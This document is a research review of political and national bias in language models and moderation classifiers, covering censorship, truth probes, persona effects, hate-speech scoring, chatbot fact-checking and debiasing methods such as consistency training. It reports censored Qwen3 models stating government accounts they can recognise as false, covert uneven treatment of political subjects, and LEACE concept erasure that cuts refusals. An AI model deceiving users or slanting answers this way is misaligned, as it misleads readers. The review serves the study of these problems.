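The Chinese model chose the American account slightly more often than the Chinese one, and the Russian model chose American accounts over Soviet ones 64 per cent of the time, so the models did not simply favour their home countries. This may be because all four learned from similar text. The American accounts may also have been more accurate or better written, but we can't tell without independent ratings. Language models drafted some of the accounts, though the researchers reviewed the drafts.

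As with party labels, swapping the country names can make a text false. A Chinese justification is usually a false description of the American view, so "both wrong" may be a sensible answer.

The correct labels are more informative because they leave the accounts accurate. When GigaChat-Max could see which country each account came from, it chose the American one 14.3 per cent of the time, down from 71.4 per cent, and "both equally correct" 61.9 per cent of the time, up from 14.3 per cent. The country names seem to have made it cautious. Asking for an unbiased answer changed how often each model chose the American account by less than 5 percentage points. Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot made them all choose the Chinese account at least 92 per cent of the time.

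The stated author of a text can have a similar effect. In an example from *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek Reasoner gave a text defending democratic values an agreement score of 95 per cent when the author was described as "a person" and 20 per cent when the author was described as "a person from China". The paper calls this anti-Chinese bias. But in another example the model justified a low score by noting that a pro-Ukrainian text departed from China's official neutrality, so it may have been judging whether the text suited its supposed author.

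The judge's knowledge of the countries can also affect the results. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models 5,600 pairs of legal scenarios in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and target. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, then compared the answers. For the United States and China, the answers favoured the United States in 154 pairs, China in 48 and neither in 64.

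In a subset of the scenarios, the researchers also hid the countries' names from the judge. Among pairs that favoured one side, China's share rose from 21 to 46 per cent, so the lean almost disappeared. Russia's share against Ukraine rose only from 18 to 28 per cent. These shares come from about 30 pairs each, and the judge may have drawn on relevant knowledge as well as prejudice when it saw the names. Still, Huang and colleagues relied on one judge that could see which country an answer favoured, and these results are a good reason not to do so.

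### Erasing the concept of politics

Research on models' internals has mostly examined why models withhold political information. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals depend on a model recognising that a prompt is political. They built 3,600 sensitive prompts from censored tweets and from questions sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries.

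They then used LEACE, which alters activations so that a linear probe can no longer detect a chosen concept in them. They defined "political" by contrasting 150 political prompts with 150 harmful prompts about non-political taboos. After they erased the concept, the refusal rate fell from 63 to 15 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21 to 9 per cent for OLMo 7B.

This is causal evidence that the refusals depended partly on political content, but some of the drop may be due to damage to the models. The refusal rate leaves out nonsensical responses, and a separate safety model, LlamaGuard 3, stopped working after the same procedure.

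The erased concept was also much broader than propaganda. "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is a political question that contains no propaganda. A model that refuses to answer it withholds information without classifying anything as manipulative or not. The erasure test included no Chinese model.

Counting refusals also misses models that answer with a government's version of events. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked nine open models about subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and about Western parallels, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University. On 16 Chinese-language questions about the CCP subjects, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of the time and its newer Qwen3.5 models never refused. But the newer models' answers averaged 5 out of 5 for pro-CCP framing, compared with 4.83 for Qwen3-8B. Gemini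 2.5 Flash assigned these scores, so the exact values are less reliable than the broad pattern.

All nine models answered the Western questions neutrally. That doesn't rule out an American baseline, because Americans discuss Kent State openly and their government isn't trying to suppress it. A better parallel would be a subject on which American officials promote a disputed account today.

*How Alignment Routes* reports probe accuracy of 93.8 to 99.0 per cent on sensitive subjects left out of the probes' training, across four models whose answers differed widely. A model can therefore recognise a sensitive subject and then refuse, answer accurately or repeat the official line. The probes detect the subject, so they would respond to a historian's account of Tiananmen as well as to propaganda about it.

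Some withholding happens outside the model, so the model's activations can't explain it. *Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025) put questions to DeepSeek through its website, and the website sometimes began to show an answer, then replaced it with a suggestion to change the subject.

### Truth probes on censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) came closer to testing recognition. It studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge that their training discourages them from stating.

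The researchers trained truthfulness probes on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to the censored subjects. Both examples in a pair contained the same answer, but one followed an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. The researchers then applied the probes to the models' answers about those subjects.

The probes could distinguish many true answers from false ones. In the smaller model, the probe did almost as well as asking the model to check the answer as if another model had written it, but in the larger model it did worse than asking. When asked this way, both censored models came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, which does not have the same censorship. So a model that writes a government's false account can often recognise that it is false. This is a good reason not to treat the rates in Huang and colleagues' study as a measure of what DeepSeek-R1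 can recognise.

A truth probe might still miss propaganda that contains only true statements, such as an answer about Xinjiang that lists new roads and schools but omits the detention camps.

The reference answers also came from GPT-4.1 mini, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash verified them. That should matter little for well-documented events, but the answers about disputed ones could reflect an American view. Every question concerned a subject censored in China, so the results can't show whether the probes detect falsehoods equally well when they favour other governments.

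### Chinese and American features

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found relevant features in both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but covers two models at once, with some features shared between the models and others reserved for one.

One of Qwen's own features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model write propaganda about Tiananmen, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect. The Chinese feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four.

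Neither feature seems to be a general propaganda feature. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the features on prompts about other countries, the models still wrote about the CCP or about American greatness. But the researchers were looking for differences between the models, so their main results would not have included a general propaganda feature that both models share.

The experiments also tested what the features make a model write, not how the features respond when it reads. To test recognition, researchers could run Chinese and American state propaganda through both Llama and Qwen, along with calm articles on the same subjects, and compare how these features and a general propaganda probe respond. If Llama's probe responded less to American propaganda and Qwen's less to Chinese propaganda, that would be direct evidence of national baselines.

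Suitable texts exist for some countries. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream sites also carried these narratives. Researchers could use the collection to test whether a model recognises Russian propaganda equally well in each language, but comparing countries would require an equally careful collection of another state's propaganda.

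## How moderation classifiers treat political speech

Platforms used automatic classifiers for hate speech and toxicity long before chatbots could check posts. Several companies sell access to their classifiers, so anyone can submit thousands of sentences that differ by a single word and compare the scores. As a result, uneven treatment is best documented for hate speech and toxicity, although most of the tests concern race, gender and religion rather than political party.

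### From a post to a decision

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes how platforms usually use moderation classifiers. A platform sends a post to a classifier, which returns a score for each of several categories, such as hate or threats. The platform sets a threshold and might delete posts that score above it, hold them temporarily, attach a warning or stop recommending them. Some platforms delete posts automatically, while others send high-scoring posts, or only those close to the threshold, to a human moderator.

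The choice of threshold affects whether uneven scores lead to uneven decisions, and a poor choice can also make a good classifier perform badly. On a collection of mostly machine-written, indirect hate speech, Google's Perspective API had an AUC of 0.83, but at the threshold used, it missed 75 per cent of the hateful sentences while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

General-purpose models can also moderate content by following a written policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers judged that 2.7 per cent of 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky broke the site's rules. Bluesky's own system, which combines automatic labels with human moderators, had caught 12 per cent of these with no false alarms. Gemini 3.5 caught 67 per cent, but 45 per cent of its flags were wrong. Adding detailed rules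 to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, so a model's strictness depends partly on the policy it receives.

### What carries over to propaganda

Like a hate-speech classifier, a propaganda detector turns text into scores and scores into flags, and it can score a post as bad just because it contains a word that often appears in bad posts. But hate speech is defined differently from propaganda. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) defines it as communication that disparages people for protected characteristics such as race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. A higher hate-speech score for the immigrant post than for the billionaire post may therefore be justified, because billionaires are not a protected group. That wouldn't justify a higher propaganda score, since both posts use the same scare tactic.

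Most tests of hate-speech systems vary who is attacked, not who is speaking. The two are connected because people mostly insult the other side, so a system that is stricter about insults to Democrats will remove more posts by Republicans. But the connection is loose, and it doesn't apply to posts that insult nobody.

### Moderating in character

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues tested whether a model moderates differently when it plays someone with strong political views. They had six open models answer the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people. For each model, they chose 100 people from each extreme corner of the results: left-authoritarian, right-authoritarian, left-libertarian and right-libertarian. The model then played each of these 400 people and judged the same items each time. Three models judged 10,000 written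 statements about groups such as Muslims, women and white people, and the other three, which can process images, judged 458 memes.

The personas barely changed the text models' accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B classified 78.0 per cent of the statements correctly without a persona and 78.3 per cent on average with one. The largest change was in a small image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy fell from 63.8 to 57.3 per cent.

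But Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5 per cent of the statements as a right-authoritarian and 36.7 per cent as a left-libertarian. The published precision and recall show what happened to its errors:

| Llama 3.1 70B, out of 10,000 statements | Right-authoritarian persona | Left-libertarian persona |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and flagged | 1,610 | 1,820 |
| Harmless but flagged | 1,540 | 1,850 |
| Hateful but missed | 570 | 360 |
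| Total errors | 2,110 | 2,210 |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% |

When playing a left-libertarian, the model wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless statements but caught about 210 more hateful ones. These differences largely offset each other, so accuracy differs by only one point. A platform that checked only accuracy would not notice that hundreds more harmless statements had been flagged.

All three text models flagged the most content with a left-libertarian persona, but the order of the other personas varied. Qwen2.5 32B flagged slightly more with a right-authoritarian persona than with a left-authoritarian or right-libertarian one.

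Civelli and colleagues then gave the text models 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all labeled hateful in the dataset. They compared left-wing and right-wing personas using odds ratios. The odds of a flag are the share of posts flagged divided by the share not flagged, and the odds ratio is the left-wing personas' odds divided by the right-wing personas' odds. A ratio above 1 means the left-wing personas flagged a larger share of the posts.

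| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 70B, left-wing personas | Llama 3.1 70B, right-wing personas | Odds ratio, Llama 3.1 70B | Odds ratio, Qwen2.5 32B | Odds ratio, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
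| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

In the two larger models, each political persona was stricter than the opposing one about attacks on its own side. Llama 3.1 8B flagged more content with the left-wing persona, whichever side was attacked, as if it had learned only that left-wing people object to more things.

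Llama 3.1 70B flagged 62.8 per cent of the 688 posts when given left-wing personas and 50.5 per cent when given right-wing ones. Much of this gap comes from the choice of posts. Judging from Qwen's averages, fewer than a third of the posts attacked the right, so the left-wing personas had far more attacks on their own side to object to. If attacks on the left and on the right counted equally, Llama's gap would shrink from 12 points to roughly 3.

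The persona also mattered more for political posts than for other hate speech. At least one of Llama 3.1 70B's personas disagreed with the others on 96 per cent of the political posts, compared with 42 per cent of the general statements. But every political post was labelled hateful, so this part of the study can't show which harmless posts the personas would have flagged.

### Why a persona doesn't reveal the default

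These experiments show how much a persona can change a model's verdicts. Civelli and colleagues do not report what share of statements the models flagged without a persona, but the published accuracy and F1 scores for the general statements imply about 36 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's default rate is close to its 36.7 per cent rate with a left-libertarian persona, which might suggest that it moderates like a left-libertarian by default.

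The smaller model's results show why that inference is weak. Its four groups of personas flagged between 28.9 and 31.3 per cent, all below its default. Playing any character seems to have made it flag less, so a default rate can't be matched to the persona with the nearest rate. The overall rate also doesn't show whether a model without a persona treats attacks on Democrats and Republicans alike. Testing that would require running the 688 political posts with no persona.

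*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of prompts on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The models classified 13,320 texts, half of them hateful, about ten demographic groups. They did this with no persona, with a centrist persona and with personas from four political extremes. Each condition used 300 combinations of instructions, context and other details. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average probability of "hate" had a standard deviation of at most 0.13 across political roles, and also at most 0.13 across persona wordings.

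An effect of 0.13 is 13 percentage points, which isn't small for a moderation system, although Debevc and colleagues call these effects modest. In the earlier study, Llama 3.1 70B's flag rates for the four corners had a standard deviation of only about 2 points, though flag rates and probabilities aren't quite the same measure. The newer study confirms that political roles can affect hate-speech scores. But rewording the instructions had an effect of 0.06 to 0.10 in all but the smallest model, so ordinary changes to a prompt can matter about as much. The study included no political targets, so it can't confirm that models playing political roles protect their own side.

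### Insults to Democrats and Republicans

An early test of default behaviour supports the complaint that moderation is biased against conservatives. For *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates and inserted the names of different groups. In January 2023, OpenAI's moderation system was more likely to flag the same insult as hateful when it targeted liberals rather than conservatives, or Democrats rather than Republicans. Adjective lists of other sizes, from 26 to 820 words, gave similar results.

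This is direct evidence of a political asymmetry in that system, because only the group's name changed. Protected status doesn't explain it, since neither party has more of it than the other. However, counting flags can exaggerate a small difference in scores if many scores are close to the threshold. The test also used only insults, so it didn't measure how the system treated ordinary political argument.

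Fasching and Lelkes later ran a much larger test, though not an exact replication. They gave seven systems, including a newer OpenAI moderation model, 958,500 hateful sentences about 125 groups, using the same insults and calls to action for every group. Averaged over the systems, sentences about racial groups scored 0.79 and sentences about ideological groups scored 0.56. A policy based on protected characteristics should produce roughly this result.

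The differences between systems were large. The table shows average scores for the same sentences about "woke people" and about "Christians".

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation model | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.417 | 0.814 |

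All six systems gave Christians more protection than "woke" people, the opposite of what would be expected if they simply protected groups associated with the left. But religion is a protected characteristic and being "woke" is not, so the result doesn't contradict Rozado's finding about Democrats and Republicans.

The study's positive sentences are more relevant to false positives. Mistral's moderation model gave favourable sentences about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0. Favourable sentences about "commies" averaged less than 0.035 across the systems, so Mistral's score for them was at most about 0.25. Mistral's model would therefore block praise for a far-right group while allowing most praise for a far-left one. It also gave positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members more than 0.99, so it may be responding to groups known for racism rather than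 to the right in general. Replacing "alt-right members" with "Republicans" would help distinguish between these explanations.

Fasching and Lelkes also inferred that OpenAI's model applies a threshold of about 0.40 to every group, and that Mistral's applies one of about 0.63. Using the same threshold for every group can't correct a difference between groups that is already in the scores.

### The politics of the people who label

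Moderation classifiers usually learn from examples that people have labelled as offensive or harmless. Sap and colleagues studied how annotators' beliefs and identities shape these labels, and Civelli and colleagues cite that work as a sign of how subjective moderation is. *xList-Hate* (2026), in its review of earlier research, adds that language models' biases come from a different source, their training data and alignment. Replacing human annotators with a model therefore changes the bias but doesn't remove it. Feng and colleagues showed that partisan text can also bias a hate-speech detector before it receives any labels.

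Liberals are not always more easily offended than conservatives. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Republicans labelled 94 per cent of posts containing the word "fuck" offensive, and Democrats 88 per cent. Democrats, but not Republicans, labelled the post "More fear-mongering." offensive, perhaps because they disagreed with its politics. That post accuses someone of a scare tactic without using one, so a classifier trained on such labels could learn to flag the accusation.

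The study also compared the annotators' judgements with those of automatic moderation systems. All the political groups agreed with the systems about equally on what was offensive, and Republicans agreed with them slightly more on what was not. So the systems' judgements did not simply mirror Democrats', though they could still be biased on particular subjects.

### When politics is itself a category of harm

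Companies also use guardrails, which are classifiers that check what users send to a chatbot and what it writes back. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails, including Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, on sentences from the web. It also tested four filters that developers use to remove unwanted text from training data.

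Qwen3Guard has a "Politically Sensitive" category, which accounted for 22.8 per cent of its unsafe verdicts on 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged. The category covered less than 1 per cent of all the sentences, so the guardrail was not blocking political speech in general. But a category for sensitive topics, unlike one for manipulation, may respond to the topic itself. If it does, it could flag a calm post about immigration as readily as one that uses a scare tactic, and the side that discusses the listed topics more would receive more flags.

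One sentence in the study accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in large numbers of foreigners for a "voter drive". All three guardrails flagged it and none of the filters did. The human verdict was to keep it, and one annotator warned that removing it would mean losing some political points of view. Conservatives complain about cases like this, but the sentence also alleges a hidden plot, so a propaganda detector might be right to flag it. A fair test would need an equally conspiratorial sentence about Republicans. The study compared genders and regions of origin but did not compare political sides.

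Its two annotators, both linguistics students, would have kept 91.3 per cent of the content that the guardrails flagged. They judged 500 sentences chosen to include many disagreements between systems, and they decided whether to remove each one from training data, which is different from blocking it in a chat. The figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten flags are wrong in normal use.

### Posts by and about minorities

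A rival complaint is that moderation silences minorities, and more studies support it. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial systems in 2024. The systems too often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenge hate speech, and harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In one extreme case, Google's system flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful. All five systems also missed much of the hate that used coded language instead of slurs.

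General-purpose models have similar problems. When it was not given a persona, Gemma 3 27B caught 96 per cent of the hate speech against LGBTQ+ people in Debevc and colleagues' test and 60 per cent of that against Christians. Judging from its precision, it also wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless texts about LGBTQ+ people and about a quarter of those about Christians. The texts about the two groups were not matched, so some of the difference could come from harder examples.

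Moderation classifiers respond to dialect as well as subject. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models label seven datasets and trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in Standard American English. When told about the dialect, the labelling models assigned African-American English tweets to categories such as "hate" and "abuse" even more often. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that signs of a speaker's ethnicity could reverse a model's classification, though larger models were more consistent.

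Some of the figures in the guardrail study are less convincing. Llama Guard flagged 38.1 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people, 21.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people and 95.9 per cent of those mentioning Central Americans. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as the erasure of marginalised groups, but a simple list of sexual words flagged 76.8, 48.5 and 99.3 per cent of the same three sets. Many of the sentences probably came from sexual content, which may partly explain the gaps.

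The same classifier can wrongly flag posts by both minorities and conservatives, so the evidence about minorities doesn't refute the complaint about conservatives. If it treats the word "Muslims" as a sign of harmful content, it may flag a Muslim woman's post about her own mosque and also a conservative's calm post about immigration from Muslim countries. The political side that names minorities in a larger share of its harmless posts will then tend to have the higher false-positive rate.

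That could be either side, since progressives name minorities when they defend them and conservatives do so when they argue about immigration or gender. None of these studies compared harmless posts written by Democrats and Republicans. Platforms' records of suspended accounts can't replace that comparison, because the two sides may also break the rules at different rates.

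## What an asymmetry would mean for misinformation detection, and how it could be corrected

The harm a skewed detector does depends on how its scores are used. A platform may delete a post, label it or pass it to a moderator, and a chatbot may tell a reader not to believe it.

### Where detectors are used

Platform moderation is the oldest use of misinformation detection, and it now relies more on language models. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a model searches for evidence, checks a claim against it and explains its verdict. The claim's political side could affect any of these steps. For example, a model might search harder for evidence against right-wing claims but weigh what it finds fairly, and a probe that measured only the final judgement would miss the problem.

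Models also help write context notes. In July 2025, X began letting AI programs propose Community Notes. The usual cross-party rating can block a slanted note, but it can't make up for notes the programs never propose about one side's posts.

Other people ask a chatbot, as X users did in the 1.7 million requests to Grok and Perplexity described earlier. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations and reported that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, policy or social issues. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share at about 10 per cent on Election Day. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, so a chatbot's uneven judgement of sources or claims could reach many people who never asked for a fact-check.

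Some monitors read a model's activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic wants such monitors because newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Anthropic already runs some in production, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors check the model's own conduct rather than other people's posts, but if one relied on a politically uneven manipulation feature, it might still raise more false alarms when the model helps a Republican with an honest campaign speech than when it helps a Democrat.

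### Who bears the errors

The invented detector described earlier has a cosine of 0.2 between its propaganda direction and the partisan direction. It wrongly flags 7.3 per cent of the right's harmless posts and 3.3 per cent of the left's, and catches 85 per cent of the right's propaganda and 75 per cent of the left's. In this hypothetical example, a platform runs it on a million political posts a day, half from each side, and a tenth of each side's posts are propaganda.

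| Posts per day | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but flagged | 14,850 | 32,850 |
| Propaganda and flagged | 37,500 | 42,500 |
| Propaganda but missed | 12,500 | 7,500 |

The detector wrongly flags 18,000 more posts from the right than from the left every day. It also misses 5,000 more pieces of left-wing than right-wing propaganda, so people who read a lot of left-wing posts are less protected.

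Penalties for repeat offences can make the gap much wider. Suppose the platform suspends anyone who gets three flags in a month, and that a right-wing user and a left-wing user each write 20 harmless posts a month. If errors are independent, the right-wing user has an 18 per cent chance of suspension and the left-wing user has a 3 per cent chance. The right-wing user is more than six times as likely to be suspended, even though the detector is only about twice as likely to flag a harmless post from the right.

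### How people respond to a chatbot's verdict

A slanted fact-checker would do less damage if people ignored verdicts from the other political side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether people do this in two experiments with 705 American adults. The experiments used left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a GPT-5.1 chatbot, each given a political persona and limited to searching news outlets from one side. Both versions also had to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes where possible.

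Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. In the first experiment, everyone used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the remaining four. In the second, participants chose one chatbot to use for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

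| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers did not assign the wrong verdicts at random. The chatbots may have erred where the available evidence was misleading, and that evidence could have misled the participants too. The ratings also came straight after the conversation, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

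Participants' perceived political distance from the chatbot had little effect on their trust in it. In the first experiment, when a true headline favoured the other side, trust rose less if participants saw the chatbot as politically distant than if they saw it as moderately close. The difference was a Cliff's delta of 0.27 (0 means that two sets of ratings overlap evenly, and 1 means that every rating in one is higher than every rating in the other). He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

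People can't be relied on to discount a skewed detector, so a false flag on an accurate right-wing post could lower trust in the post even among conservatives. Letting people choose their own detector could make matters worse. When participants could choose a chatbot, 89 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was somewhat less accurate on true headlines (80 to 86 per cent, against 88 to 91 per cent for the left-leaning one).

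### Correcting a detector

A sensible first step is to balance the training examples. Giving each side the same share of the propaganda examples as of the harmless ones removes the tilt that lopsided examples cause in a mean-difference probe. It doesn't remove any overlap between scare tactics and political side that the model already had. Each side's examples must also use the same techniques, because a detector trained on left-wing slogans and right-wing scare tactics may learn to associate fear with the right. Most of the work is finding and labelling new texts, because the standard English corpus has too few left-wing examples for giving them more weight to be enough.

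A matched-pair audit then measures the remaining tilt, which is needed to tell whether the corrections worked. The audit requires about a thousand calm posts per side, as calculated earlier, and the platform should repeat it whenever the model, the threshold or the written policy changes. The platform also has to keep the test posts out of training, or the detector may learn to treat the two sides equally only on those posts.

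If a gap remains, the platform could set a separate threshold for each side. For the invented detector, raising the right's threshold from 1.645 to 1.84 and lowering the left's to 1.45 would give both sides a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and catch about 80 per cent of each side's propaganda. This equalises both error rates only because, in this example, a scare tactic raises scores by the same amount on both sides. If it raised them more on one side, two thresholds could equalise one error rate but usually not both.

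The platform would also have to classify every post as left-wing or right-wing. Suppose it gets this right 83 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the propaganda score. The false-positive rate would then be about 5.9 per cent for right-wing posts and 4.5 per cent for left-wing posts. Those rates are much closer together than 7.3 and 3.3, but the platform would now be keeping political labels on posts or users. If it sorted by account, it might delete a sentence from one user and leave the identical sentence from another, which would be very hard to defend in public.

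Removing the partisan direction from the probe avoids sorting anyone. If *w* is the probe's direction and *p* is the partisan direction, both of length one, the corrected direction is

*w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*p*)*p*

If *w* has a cosine of 0.2 with the political direction, *w*′ still has a cosine of 0.98 with *w*, so the probe would probably lose little of its ability to detect propaganda. The correction also takes little compute, because it changes only the probe. But it removes only one direction, and political side may affect the score through others. It also doesn't change the verdicts the model gives in words. Changing those would mean ablating the direction inside the model, which can damage the model, as it did LlamaGuard 3 in Yadav and colleagues' experiment.

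Another approach is for the detector to name the technique a post uses rather than call the post propaganda. For the immigrant post, it could report "appeal to fear: threatens the reader's children without giving evidence". Readers can check this description against the post, and it makes no claim about the author's intent. They can also see whether the billionaire post gets the same description. But honest campaigners use fear and slogans too, so a platform shouldn't delete posts for using these techniques. The reports may also be inaccurate, since even the best model in Creanga and colleagues' test listed many techniques that annotators had not marked.

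Human review can catch many of the remaining mistakes. Wei and colleagues call for systems that keep people involved and make decisions that others can audit. The invented detector flags 127,700 posts a day, so at a minute each, reviewing them would take about 266 people working eight-hour shifts. Even if these reviewers made no mistakes, they would never see the 20,000 propaganda posts that the detector missed, 12,500 of which are left-wing. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of unflagged posts. They should judge each post before seeing the detector's label, and the sample should go to people from both parties, since annotators tend to miss propaganda they agree with.

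### Training a model to treat both sides alike

These corrections leave the model unchanged, but *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a way to retrain it. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, study what they call covert political bias, in which a model states no opinion but treats the two sides differently. In one example, GPT-5.5 gives a long, harsh critique of Christianity but refuses to write the same "blanket attack" on Islam and offers a more qualified critique.

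They sort 38 techniques of covert bias into seven categories:

- selecting information, such as citing only the studies that suit one side
- framing and emphasis, such as burying a point in the middle of a paragraph
- loaded wording, such as "regime" for "government"
- assigning agency, such as blaming one side's failures on its character and the other's on circumstances
- choosing and describing sources, as in "respected analyst" and "partisan blogger"
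- deflecting criticism, for example by attacking the critic
- double standards of proof

To measure the bias, they paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject was, using five wordings, for 1,000 pairs of requests in total. A judge model then gave two kinds of score. Sentiment Consistency measured how differently the two answers in a pair treated their subjects, and Helpfulness Consistency measured how fully each answer did what the user had asked.

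A model could score well on evenness by hedging on everything, which is unhelpful, or on helpfulness by writing whatever slant the user requests, which may leave every answer slanted. Using both measures guards against this.

The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts for each measure. On the sentiment prompts, a judge placed each answer on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing example, and answers in the middle received the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer received little reward even if perfectly balanced. On the other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training, and GPT-5.5 judged the final results. The last column shows scores on a separate test published by Anthropic.

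| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |

After training, the small model beat every larger one on all three measures. Instructions alone achieved much less. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent.

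Helpfulness Consistency measures average helpfulness rather than consistency, so a model that helped one side fully and the other half the time would score about the same as one that helped both sides three quarters of the time. Some of the pairs are also poor matches, such as "systemic racism" with "rugged individualism" and "empathy" with "logic". A fair writer would be less willing to argue that systemic racism is good than that individualism is, so a perfect Sentiment Consistency score may be the wrong goal. If the left-wing examples used in training were milder than the right-wing ones, the midpoint between them would lean left. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest using examples written and labelled by people.

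### Whether even answers imply an even concept

The researchers scored the retrained model's answers but not its activations, so a scare-tactic direction inside it could be as uneven as before. Tam found that partisan structure can survive alignment, and training that rewards only answers might leave the early layers unchanged and correct the imbalance in later ones.

The training also changed kinds of answers it did not reward. On a scale of policy preferences where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5, Qwen3-14B moved from −8.1 to −5.0. It also valued the lives of people with different political views more equally when forced to choose between them. These results make a purely superficial change less likely, but they are still based on the model's answers rather than on measurements of its internal concepts.

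The distinction matters to anyone who builds a detector from a probe. A platform might choose a chatbot because it scores 98 per cent for even-handedness, then train a scare-tactic probe on its activations. The platform could infer very little about the probe from that score. Researchers could test the probe by running matched posts through Qwen3-14B before and after the training and comparing the gaps in probe scores.

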